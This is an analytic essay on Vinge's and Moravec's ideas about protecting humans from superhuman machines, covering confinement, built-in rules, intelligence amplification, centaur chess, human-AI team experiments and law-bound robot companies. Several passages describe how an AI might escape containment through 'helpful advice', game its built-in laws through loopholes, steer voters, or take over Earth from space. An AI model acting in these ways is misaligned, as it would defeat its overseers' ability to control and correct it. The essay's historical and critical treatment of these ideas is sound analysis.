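A present-day defender's best answer is that AI will do the missing research. Kurzweil imagined scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, who could make a century's progress in an hour. Even a much smaller speed-up might bring uploading within a few years of superhuman machines, where unaided neuroscience might need many decades. The defender could well be right about speed. But as in Moravec's operating room, people would depend on superior machines, which would do the research and perhaps the surgery. People would have to be able to trust or control those machines before anyone could upload.

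A defender might avoid this by relying on limited tools. Software that traces nerve fibres, for example, can work very well without being able to plan or deceive. Such tools could speed up uploading without adding to the danger. But they would not slow anyone else's work on AI, and uploading is so far behind that they would have to save decades. Governments could also hold AI back until uploading was ready, though Vinge thought that none would. If they did, the delay, rather than uploading, would be protecting people, and it would have to last as long as the research took.

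In praise printed at the front of Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called it "a survival guide". Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes the book's forecast that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". If those dates are right, people would spend up to sixteen years beside machines at or above their own level before the merger was complete, and the merger could not protect them during that time.

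Even people who were uploaded in time might not keep up with AIs for long. The critic in The Anarchist Library argued that AIs unburdened by a human mind would soon overtake them, and quoted a 1993 passage in which Moravec compared a human mind in cyberspace to someone in a deep-diving suit, plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Moravec thought such a person might buy better mental processes from the AIs and gradually replace her own until she was much like them. The critic credited him with honesty for admitting this, but feared that even well-disposed AIs would come to see uploads as a liability once they had nothing useful to offer. Neither man could know how AIs would treat those who were no use to them. But an upload who kept up in Moravec's way would depend on the AIs to keep selling her improvements, which they could stop doing.

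## Was amplifying human intelligence meant to be safer than building AI?

Uploading could protect people only if it arrived before dangerous machines did. Intelligence amplification (IA) seemed to avoid this problem because it begins with tools that people already use. Vinge had concluded that bans, confinement and built-in rules would all fail to protect people from superhuman machines, and in 1993 he turned to IA, hoping it would be safer than AI.

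### Why bans, locks and rules would fail

Vinge thought that competition would defeat any real ban like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, which forbids building "a machine in the form of the mind of man". History partly supports him. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. But the United States had already given up its own programme, so fear of rivals does not always prevent restraint. Vinge could answer that a single violation would defeat a ban on superhuman machines, because whoever built the first one would start the runaway for everybody.

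Vinge then considered confinement, which means keeping a superhuman machine cut off from the world so that people can use its answers safely. He attributed the idea to Drexler, who thought people could surround such machines with physical barriers or rules and examine their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a narrow data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, over some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

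A small calculation shows how uneven this contest is. If the masters take two minutes to read a page of advice, the prisoner has

2 minutes × 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 minutes, or almost four years,

to plan the next page. Vinge thought that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years inside.

The prisoner in this example is faster than the masters but no cleverer, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would be a much deeper difference, and asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity with Vinge on the email list of the Extropians, the enthusiasts whose magazine had printed Hanson's paper on uploads. Vinge remarked there that uploading in its most conservative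 form would give only weak superhumanity, because it would run ordinary minds on faster clocks. But if confinement fails against a mind that is merely fast, it should also fail against a fast human mind, such as Moravec's patient with the speed control turned up.

The prisoner escapes only if the masters act on advice that they cannot fully check. The shorter 1993 version leaves this out and says only that the prisoner finds "a way to escape". The masters could protect themselves by accepting only answers that a simple program can verify, such as mathematical proofs. That would make escape much harder, but they would have to give up designs for medicines, factories and weapons, which are the main reasons for building the machine. A rival who accepted the designs would get ahead, so the case against confinement also depends on competition.

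Vinge openly made the same argument against built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws that forbid robots to harm people. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous model. He was sorry to give up the idea. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, who could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. He added that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being.

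He did not estimate how much the rules would reduce a machine's ability, and his conclusion depends on that. If the reduction is small, most buyers should prefer a machine that reliably does them no harm. If it is large, as it might be in a war where one side's machines have to stop and consider whom they will hurt, he is probably right.

Vinge thought that the people who started the Singularity could choose conditions that made it less hostile to them. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. He examined one option, intelligence amplification (IA), at length.

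### Four roads, one of them easier

Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence:

- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman being.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
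- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

When Vinge introduced IA, he described it as the road through networks and interfaces. He said all the roads except biology depended on better computer hardware. In notes he added in 2003, which appear in a later reprint, he wrote that biology depended on it too, though indirectly. Anyone who makes computers faster to help people think is therefore also helping those who want to build an AI.

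The idea was older than Vinge's name for it. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote in the 1950s about amplifying intelligence as machines amplify muscle power, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a programme for augmenting human intellect in 1962. When Vinge reread Good's 1965 paper for his notes, he found that Good had also speculated about a symbiosis between people and machines. Good saw it as a possible step towards the ultraintelligent machine, not a substitute for it.

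Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. Human minds have already solved the hardest problems, so building on one ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then building all of it into a machine. He did not connect this claim to safety, but if competition rewards whatever works first, IA can shape the outcome only by getting ahead of AI, as uploading would also have to.

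Networks advanced very quickly, as Vinge expected. But the Internet, which he counted as IA, also sped up AI by supplying much of the text on which developers trained the language models of the 2020s. Connections between brains and computers have advanced far more slowly than those models.

Vinge also offered two precedents from biology. Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that present-day life began as an accessory to a more primitive kind of life made of growing crystals. Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a major force in evolution. Vinge cited them as evidence that a new kind of life can grow out of an old one, but what happened to the older partner is less encouraging. In Cairns-Smith's account, living things no longer contain the crystals. In Margulis's best-known example, bacteria that moved into larger cells still survive there but can no longer live anywhere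 else.

### What Vinge wanted people to build

Vinge wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI, though he did not call for spending less on AI. He listed projects that would matter more once researchers saw this, and an ordinary computer science department could take on most of them.

Vinge suggested pairing people with computers on problems that researchers usually left to machines. His example was hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by making one small improvement after another. Such problems are hard to picture when they have many variables, and he thought that good displays and controls could let a person's intuition help. He also wanted people and computers to make art together, as the animator Karl Sims had already done by combining computer graphics with human taste, and he wanted some chess tournaments to admit teams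 of humans and computers. He complained that the decision-support systems of the day behaved too much like oracles, and wanted users to guide the program as much as it informed them. He also wanted interfaces that freed people from sitting at a desk, though he saw that businesses were already paying for those.

Vinge proposed that group software treat a team on a local network as a "combination organism" with its own rules of order. The software might keep a meeting on its subject, separate members' expertise from their egos and give everyone the same databases. In the symposium paper, he said he meant working teams and not political meetings, where such software "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules!" The shorter version omits this warning. The warning applies well beyond politics, because whoever designs a system that amplifies people's thinking has some power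 over everyone who uses it.

Vinge thought the Internet was moving fastest of all and wrote in the symposium paper that it might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". He believed the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without Usenet, a worldwide discussion network where the people who maintained those systems helped one another.

The remaining projects would connect nerves directly to machines. Engineers could already make devices that passed signals from nerves to silicon, and Vinge thought artificial limbs would give them a commercial reason to continue. A link into the brain that carried only 100 bits a second would not need exact placement, because the brain could learn to use it, and it would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but its builders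 would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

A fast connection that added to the brain's existing pathways, rather than borrowing one, would be much harder still. Vinge said that putting a grid of electrodes into a fully formed brain certainly wouldn't work. He wondered whether the grid could be in place while the brain formed, and proposed trying this in animal embryos. He expected no amplified intelligence in the first years of such research.

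Even a perfect link might add little to what a person knows. Landauer's experiments, which Minsky relied on, suggested that people retain no more than about two bits a second. At that rate, the slow link would deliver 50 times as much as its owner could retain, and the fast one 500,000 times as much. The computer would have to do most of the remembering, and probably a growing share of the thinking. A person might direct such a system very well, but her brain would contribute less and less to the result.

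### Two versions of the verdict

After describing the projects, Vinge wrote that he had hoped to find "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", since intelligence amplification would at least let people take part in the change. He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

One objection was that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Another was that millions of years of evolution had taught humans to see competition as deadly. Vinge thought that much of this deadliness might be unnecessary in a modern economy, where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises, but amplified people would still carry the old instincts. A mind designed from scratch might turn out much kinder than one built on "fang and talon".

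In the 1993 symposium paper, Vinge credited the remark about the elite to an informal reviewer, but in the shorter article from the same year he made it in his own voice. He also thought, in the symposium paper, that people could see it as a nightmare if the whole Internet woke up along with all of humanity, and he cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*. He later cut this worry. Without it, the trouble with IA seems to be that too few people would get it, and sharing it more widely looks like the answer.

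In 2003 Vinge added comments to many parts of the essay, including the passages on software, chess and the speed of the change, but not to his verdict on safety.

### The later talks

In the 1998 email discussion with Finney and colleagues, Vinge guessed how likely different outcomes were. He ranked a very abrupt change arising from networks of tiny devices first, and no Singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification (IA) tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as one creature, which Vinge thought would probably arrive gently. He agreed that IA might develop slowly, but said that once it happened it might be explosive, and that it could "sneak up on us" from research that seemed unrelated to it.

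In the 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or even more than a century. His worst case was an arms race between two countries, each with a secret project for superhuman power. The equivalent of decades of human espionage might take place in the last few hours of the race, by which time people would have surrendered all control to some very destructive purpose. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff but hardly for a hard one.

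In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) used shorter periods, perhaps less than 100 hours for a hard takeoff and some years for a soft one. He also made his strongest case for IA, as a way of getting a soft takeoff. Thousands of researchers were already working on IA, many of whom never thought about the Singularity. IA might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. This might not slow anything down, but it could allow "some thoughtful consideration and control". Together with the Internet, IA might also let huge numbers of people watch what was happening and offer sensible advice.

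Vinge then repeated an objection from his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis said that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in the backs of their brains, and that machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive. If people were going to turn themselves into gods, he said, he would trust only one person to go first, and he patted his own chest. Vinge accepted everything except the last part. Because nobody could ban secret military work on IA, he suggested encouraging public research and letting as many people as possible benefit from it. He argued that humanity as a whole is already wiser than any individual, and that technology could draw on this wisdom a little at a time.

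Five years later, at a conference on applications of AI, Vinge (2010) said in *The Technological Singularity* that many enthusiasts saw IA as "a safe and comforting path". They reasoned that if people kept getting smarter, the Singularity might be no harder to understand than earlier technological revolutions. But Vinge argued that if the change was sudden, extreme IA would not be especially safe, because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded". He added that IA could also come gradually, but he was less hopeful about how long the human part would matter, because networks could connect only a few billion people while the machines had far more room to grow.

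By 2010, then, Vinge thought the safety of IA depended on how fast it arrived. But a gradual change would be safer whether it came through IA or AI. In 2005 his examples of a soft takeoff were the books of Kurzweil and Moravec, and Moravec's robots reach human intelligence without amplifying human minds. IA is safer than AI only if it makes the change slower or easier to steer. Vinge gave reasons to hope that it might be easier to steer, but conceded that it might not be slower.

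The 2010 talk ended with a hope that did not depend on IA. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued that the future might not need humans. Vinge replied that machines might always lack some of the strengths of living things, and that any being can suffer a disaster, so superhuman minds should welcome ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup". This argument gives machines a reason to keep some people alive, but not to keep many alive or to let them run their own affairs.

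### Would an amplified person be kinder than a new machine?

Vinge feared that evolved instincts would make amplified people dangerous. But in the best future he could describe, humans become their own successors, and their "knowledge of our roots" tempers whatever injustice occurs. Evolution made people competitive but also made them care about children and friends. An amplified person would start with all these motives, while a mind designed from scratch would have only those its makers managed to give it.

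His hope for a kinder machine also fits poorly with his case against rules. He thought competition would push developers to remove any restriction that made a machine less able. If so, it would also push them to remove kindness wherever it had the same effect. He wrote only that a new mind "might possibly" be more benign, and never explained who would make it so.

The language models of 2026 do not closely resemble Gannis's machines either. They did not evolve. Developers trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of rivalry and revenge as well as sympathy, so they have learned much of what people say about fighting without having had to fight.

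A more serious difficulty is that IA and AI are hard to keep apart. Vinge saw that advances in one would often help the other. A program that can help an engineer design a chip is well on the way to designing one alone, and someone will try to make it do so. His argument about rules then applies to the human partner. If a team works faster without its human member, and rivals drop theirs, competition will favour dropping her. IA can protect people only while a person improves the team or somebody insists on keeping one for other reasons. Human-computer teams have existed long enough to provide some evidence about this.

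### Centaurs at the chessboard

Of all Vinge's projects, human-computer chess teams have the clearest record, because chess strength is easy to measure. Vinge later found that Good had already proposed such teams in 1965, along with shuffling the pieces' starting positions. Vinge had also put computer-assisted tournaments into his 1984 novel *The Peace War*.

The mathematician Ingo Althöfer of the University of Jena tested a simple form of teamwork that he called 3-Hirn, or "triple brain". Two chess programs each suggest a move and a human chooses between them. In several experiments an amateur raised the strength of programs much better than himself by more than a class. A class is usually 200 rating points, and the standard formula turns a lead of that size into an expected score of

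1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76,

so the team should take about three points out of every four against a program playing alone. The amateur could not have found most of the good moves himself, but he could often tell which of two suggestions was better.

Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, introduced "advanced chess" at León in Spain in June 1998. According to *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, he used the program Fritz 5 and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, used ChessBase 7.0. They played six games with an hour each per game, and could consult a database of earlier games only in the third and fourth. They tied 3–3 and Kasparov won a playoff. Polhill (1998), in the *Independent* column *Chess*, called the match "an utterly futile exercise" and thought the only decent chess came in the five-minute playoff, when neither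 player had time to use his laptop.

León is also weak evidence on whether teams are stronger. Both players had computers and neither faced a computer on its own, so the match could not show what the humans added. Open "freestyle" tournaments were a better test, since anyone could enter with any combination of people and programs. Two little-known Americans, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first tournament of one series in 2005, in a field that included grandmasters. Their skill at handling chess software turned out to matter more than a grandmaster's knowledge of chess.

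Teams of humans and computers did not keep their advantage over programs alone. By 2006 commercial programs had beaten the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen was among those who doubted that teams still had any major advantage. Kasparov still believed in 2017 that a well-run team could beat the best computer, but in that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an unaided program came first and the best team with a human in it came third. A person could therefore improve a chess program's play for perhaps ten years after programs overtook the best human players.

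People might keep a useful role for longer in other fields than in chess, where the rules settle what counts as winning. In politics or medicine, somebody has to decide what to aim for. In his 2010 talk, Vinge passed on the novelist David Brin's suggestion that computers might supply the processing power of an amplified mind while the organic part supplied desires and aims, which people have always been good at. But a person who sets goals for a machine whose work she cannot check is in much the same position as the slow masters outside the house in Vinge's thought experiment.

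### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have also tested teams of people and AI on many other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these reported 370 results from 106 experiments.

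The researchers at MIT distinguished "augmentation", where a human and an AI together do better than the human alone, from "synergy", where they do better than either alone. To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in average score by the typical spread of scores, which gives a measure called Hedges' g. A value of 0.5 means that the human and AI together were ahead by half of that spread, and a negative value means that they were behind.

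| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks of choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the human alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

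AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan, their business school, that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better. The gain for creative tasks is uncertain, because it comes from only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero.

The change of sign in the last two rows matters most for Vinge's question. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated it with an experiment that used the same kind of AI advice for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. The researchers suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task can also tell when to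 ignore it, while people who are worse overrule it at the wrong times.

Intelligence amplification is supposed to protect people when machines are better than they are, but the experiments found that human partners made the results worse in those cases. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its suggestions, made no significant difference on average. If that holds for more serious decisions, giving people more information about a machine that outperforms them will not be enough to let them correct it.

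The experiments do not fully test IA, however. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and the human decided, the oracle-like arrangement that Vinge had criticised in 1993. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between human and AI in advance. On average, those teams beat both partners working alone (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative. The researchers also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a team might be most valuable. Results varied so widely that the averages predict little about any particular team.

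AI has improved a great deal since the experiments ended in June 2023. If the pattern still holds, a human partner probably now lowers the score on more tasks. That could change if people and AI divided the work better, or because AI is increasingly used to create things instead of choosing between options. To find out, researchers would have to keep measuring the AI alone as well as the team. Vaccaro and colleagues complained that studies of generative AI rarely did this.

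They also pointed out that average accuracy is not the only thing that matters. In reading X-rays or deciding on bail, a rare mistake can do great harm, and it may be worth keeping a person who catches such mistakes even if she lowers the average. The same reasoning supports keeping people in charge of superhuman machines. But an employer who kept her would have to accept worse results every day to avoid a disaster that might never come, while competitors who had dropped their human partners did better. Vinge had argued that nobody could resist that kind of pressure for long.

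## What was to protect the people who stayed human?

Uploading and intelligence amplification would not protect people who wanted neither. Vinge hoped that the new minds would treat such people kindly, and Minsky hardly mentioned them. In *The Age of Robots*, written as a chapter of a planned book, Moravec described in some detail how they might live, and he returned to the subject in *Robot*. People would keep the right to vote, live on taxes paid by automated companies and design those companies to want to obey human law. He expected this arrangement in about 2050 but did not think it would last.

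### A pension from birth

Moravec started with the problem of how people would earn a living. He expected robots to replace so many workers that sharing out the remaining work would cut the average working day to almost nothing. He thought people could not then support themselves just by serving and amusing one another. Waiters and musicians can buy food today because some of their customers work in farming and manufacturing and pass money back to them. Robots would not buy meals or music, so if they did all the farming and manufacturing, money would flow into those industries and stay there, until the robots were filling warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

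The companies' owners would still collect and spend dividends. Moravec compared the result to feudal society, with robots as the serfs, shareholders as the lords and everyone else competing to sell the lords services. He doubted that a majority with a vote and plenty of free time would put up with it. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec thought Social Security, the American state pension, could also spread the money. It already paid retired people out of current workers' wages and would soon need help from general taxes. Governments could tax the robot companies to pay for it and lower the retirement age until it reached birth.

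*Robot* gave a reason to prefer taxes to shares. According to *We, robots?*, a review in *The Globe and Mail* (Dewdney, 1999), Moravec predicted that capitalism would end within a century because companies that paid their owners would lose to companies that did not. If reinvested profits earn 20 percent a year, a company that reinvests everything will grow to 6.2 times its original size in ten years, while one that pays a tenth of its profits to shareholders will grow to 5.2 times.

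A tax that took the same tenth from every company would not put any of them at a disadvantage. But if one country charged the tax and another did not, companies in the first would fall behind. Moravec recognised this problem. He expected communities that taxed too heavily to drive companies away and learn restraint, and he thought poor countries could attract robot factories with lower taxes, since the factories would need no trained workers. He told Blair that international rules, perhaps run by something like the UN organisations or the World Bank, could make robot companies pay taxes to the local population wherever they settled. The pension would then depend on governments cooperating, and Vinge had doubted that they could do so over AI.

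Moravec's evidence that people can live well without having to work came from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers paid with oil money did the work he expected robots to do. Most citizens seemed happy, and their literacy and life expectancy were among the world's highest. The only threat he saw to these countries' stability came from poorer neighbours. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, and foreign armies had to drive it out. The humans he expected robots to support would likewise have hungrier neighbours in space.

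### Companies that want to obey

Moravec saw no reason to extend the vote to robots and called it one of the very few advantages that humans would keep. He had few qualms about holding superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage". Enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, he argued, but engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role, just as evolution produced the worker castes of social insects. Easton (1999), in the *Analog* review column *The Reference Library*, described these robots as "happy slaves". Moravec believed that programs could have real feelings, so on his own view he was proposing to manufacture minds that would never want their freedom.

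Votes alone could not control companies far cleverer than the voters. The law already treats companies partly as people. They can own property and make contracts, and courts can fine or dissolve them. Moravec wanted to go further and write the law into the companies' minds.

That mind would work like the mind of his fourth-generation robot. Powerful reasoning and simulation modules would make plans and predict the results. Much simpler conditioning modules would then judge each result as desirable or undesirable. These simpler modules would hold an elaborate version of Asimov's laws, perhaps the whole of corporate law with human rights included, and weights to settle conflicts between one law and another. Moravec gave no formula, but a simple version would be

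score of a plan = expected profit − the sum, over all laws, of (weight of the law × how badly the plan breaks it).

Suppose a company could save $5 million by dumping poisonous waste, but the weight on the relevant law counts this as a $50 million loss. The plan scores $45 million below a lawful one, so the company drops it without an inspector having to step in. Moravec thought that companies built this way would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

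The scheme also addresses one of Vinge's objections to rules, that competition would favour machines without them. Every company on Earth would have the same laws, and "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies jointly boycott or attack any that went wrong. Anti-trust clauses would limit collusion and make overgrown companies split into competitors. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people, because Moravec expected some individuals to keep making trouble. He thought they could do little harm without advanced machines of their own, because robots would serve everyone else as sentries, detectives, bodyguards and doctors able to rebuild people from fragments or digital recordings. He suggested that the police clauses might also grow into a planetary defence against threats from the rest of the solar system.

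The police clauses require companies to act together, which the anti-trust clauses are meant to prevent. Companies that could quickly combine against an outlaw could also combine against the voters, and only the built-in laws would hold them back. Policing would therefore help if one company developed a fault, but not if they all shared one, such as a mistake in the common text of the law.

### The escape clause

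Nobody could write laws into a human brain in this way, so a person who became a robot would have a company's powers without its restraints. Moravec also expected some people to seek conversion in secret if governments banned it, with "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found out. His compromise was "a radical escape clause". People on Earth could improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted major growth or conversion into a robot would have to give up

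- legal standing as a human being,
- the protection of the corporate police,
- the pension,
- the vote, and
- the right to live on Earth.

In return, they would get a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom there without help or interference from Earth.

In the 1970s Moravec had offered mind transfer to people who did not want machines to leave them behind. Under the escape clause, transfer was considered a danger to everyone who stayed human, and anyone who chose it had to leave Earth and give up its protections. Dewdney worried at first that Moravec, a libertarian, had turned authoritarian, then decided that all the regulations were ways of getting superintelligences off the planet.

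Moravec thought voters might let emigrants hedge by leaving one copy of themselves on Earth, "psychologically modified to prefer staying", while a bolder copy left. By his own view of identity, both copies would start out with an equal claim to be the original. But the modification removes the wish that led the person to apply. It also sets a precedent, since voters who can make contentment a condition of staying could treat other restless people the same way.

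### Hanson's objections

Moravec sent the chapter to the Extropians' email list, where Hanson reviewed it on 25 July 1993 (Extropians Digest, 1993). Hanson found Moravec sloppier in economics than in physics. He argued that machines could replace labour without causing great inequality if people took Moravec's advice and owned assets besides their ability to work, so he was not convinced that Moravec's redistribution was necessary. According to a later post on Econlib, an economics website, Hanson came to believe that people would live far better than their subsistence wages allowed because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

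Moravec replied the next day, in the following issue of the Extropians Digest. He wrote that people can choose friends who plan ahead, but they can't choose their relatives, several of whom would probably fail if their lives depended on investing well. Clever people also make mistakes or have bad luck, he added. He asked how anyone who had lost their savings, and whose work was "almost worthless", could catch up. This is a strong reply, because people who go bankrupt today can usually look for a job. His later prediction in *Robot* makes it stronger, since even careful investors would suffer if the companies that paid them kept losing to companies that did not.

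They also disagreed about whether wealth brings peace. Moravec had written that prosperity should remove most of the instinctive triggers of aggression. Hanson answered that people were already richer than the ancients could have imagined, yet aggression continued. Moravec thought this was because civilisation makes people work much harder than is natural, which puts them under the same stress as a shortage would. He said that tribal villages do not go to war in good times. Neither could point to a large population that had lived without work long enough to settle the question.

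Hanson's main objection was that Moravec had imagined a peaceful welfare state on Earth and ruthless competition in space, although the two places were "hardly different enough" to justify the contrast. He argued that if people could impose laws on robots on Earth, they should be able to do so elsewhere in the solar system, and that if competition wiped out slow-growing societies in space, it should do the same on Earth. He suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had put them in different places.

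Moravec conceded that his protection for humans would be temporary. In "the easiest future", he wrote, robots take over as soon as they can and "biology is a dead duck". His own plan relied on careful design of society and robots, and it "holds the fort a little longer" in one unusual place, Earth. The planet's "wimpy welfare system" could make little headway against the life beyond it, but it could defend Earth for a time.

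He could have said more for the border between Earth and space. Rules are easier to enforce close to home, and companies on Earth have human customers to please. But this explains only why the two societies might differ at first. Suppose that the machines in space begin with a thousandth of Earth's strength and double it every two years, while Earth takes ten years to double. The machines gain 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 doublings a year on Earth and need about ten to draw level, which takes

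10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 years.

In his headings, Moravec dated humanity's retirement "around 2050" and life in space "2100 and beyond", so someone who drew the pension from birth could easily live to see it end.

Moravec held to this view in *Robot*. In his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that people could create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to support humanity "for a while", as some children can be persuaded to look after elderly parents. This would take planning and "diligent maintenance", and he thought the future belonged to the "wild" intelligences beyond human control. *Robots* (1999), an article about the book in The Futurist, reported his suggestion that retired people might have the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve.

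### Loopholes

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Charles Platt asked Moravec whether robot companies that people had programmed to compete would look for loopholes in their instructions, steal from one another and cheat on their taxes. Moravec answered that there would be police provisions and anti-trust clauses. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that crafting the machines and their laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

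In the 1993 chapter, Moravec wrote that properly built companies would have no desire to cheat but might find "creative interpretations" of the laws, which would therefore need a period of tuning. Under the scoring formula, a company could harm people without wanting to cheat. It compares a great many plans, and a plan that hurts people keeps its full score if the conditioning modules fail to count the harm as a breach. Better planners will find more such plans, while the modules that check them stay simple. AI researchers now call this specification gaming and regularly see it in much weaker systems. People would have to notice the harm and correct the modules, although the company would be far better than they are at foreseeing the effects of its plans.

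Voters would also be open to influence from the companies they were supposed to control. Moravec expected companies to learn to steer their customers, but he discussed this only in relation to what people buy. A company that can steer purchases can presumably also steer votes on its taxes or its built-in laws. Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want all this progress. Moravec replied that "they'll get used to it", and that nobody would force it on them because they would choose each generation of robots in the market. The last generation would explain to its owners why they should not do something they wanted to do, "because it loves you". Owners who trusted such a robot might well take its advice on how to vote.

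There might not be much time to tune the laws either. Steve Witham, another member of the Extropians' list, thought that AIs would come to dominate the economy soon after the first one reached human level, because large amounts of hardware would probably be ready before the software was. Once a copy of an AI got out to a public file server, he wrote, "it's all over". Moravec could reply that his robots would take four decades to reach human level, so people could test earlier versions of the laws on less capable machines. But those machines would not yet be clever enough to find the worst loopholes.

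### Orphans in space

Moravec expected the arrangement to fail from outside even if the laws on Earth worked. Companies would need huge research projects to keep winning customers, and governments would heavily tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth. Both would push research into space, where the sunlight and vacuum that kill living things suit machines. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid. The colony would use local material and energy to build a research station of almost any size and radio its designs home.

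If the parent company then went bankrupt, nobody would be left to supervise the station. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The station would still have its built-in laws, but they would rarely apply so far from people and taxes, and they would matter less and less as the station redesigned itself. The safeguards on Earth make this outcome more likely, because the taxes drive dangerous work into space and the anti-trust clauses preserve the competition that bankrupts companies.

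Moravec had some hope that the Exes, which included both orphaned companies and former humans, would stay decent. Each might keep its basic principles in a "constitution" that it rarely changed, even while it redesigned everything else. Exes could also remember billions of individuals, so cheats would find it hard to get partners. But he expected constitutions to evolve by natural selection, which would favour whatever helped an Ex to spread. A good reputation is also useful for dealing with others who have something to offer, so an Ex that took the Earth from its inhabitants would lose trading partners only if other Exes minded.

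Moravec told Platt that the machines in space would develop faster than those on Earth, and that sooner or later they would want the Earth itself. He did not expect humanity to "last long under these conditions". He believed the takeover would be "swift and painless", because the machines would be so far ahead that people would not understand what had happened to them. This would spare people fear, but it would also leave them no chance to resist or negotiate.

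### Preservation by simulation

Moravec's consolation was that the conquering machines would re-create the people they had replaced. He had posted the opening of his next chapter to the list the day after Hanson's review. In it, an expanding cyberspace that absorbs living worlds as simulations reaches the Earth at nearly the speed of light. Earth's "conservative, somewhat backward" robot defenders are helpless, but they and the people they guard may live on inside it. Moravec told Platt that the machines would re-create people because they would be interested in them, as people are interested in the origins of life, and because it would take very little effort.

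In the chapter, Moravec worked out how little it might cost. He allowed fewer than 10^15 bits for a brain and a thousand times as much for a body and its surroundings, so

10^15 × 1,000 = 10^18 bits for a person, and

10^18 × 10^10 people = 10^28 bits for everyone alive, with room to spare.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein calculated a limit on how much information a given mass can hold in a given space. For the matter of one human body, the limit is about 10^45 bits, enough to store the whole population 10^17 times over. Nobody knows how to come anywhere near this limit, and the small amount of matter needed shows only that machines could preserve people, not that they would. Moravec added with amusement that the machines could use data compression to remove "the redundant stuff that isn't important", which left them to decide what was important.

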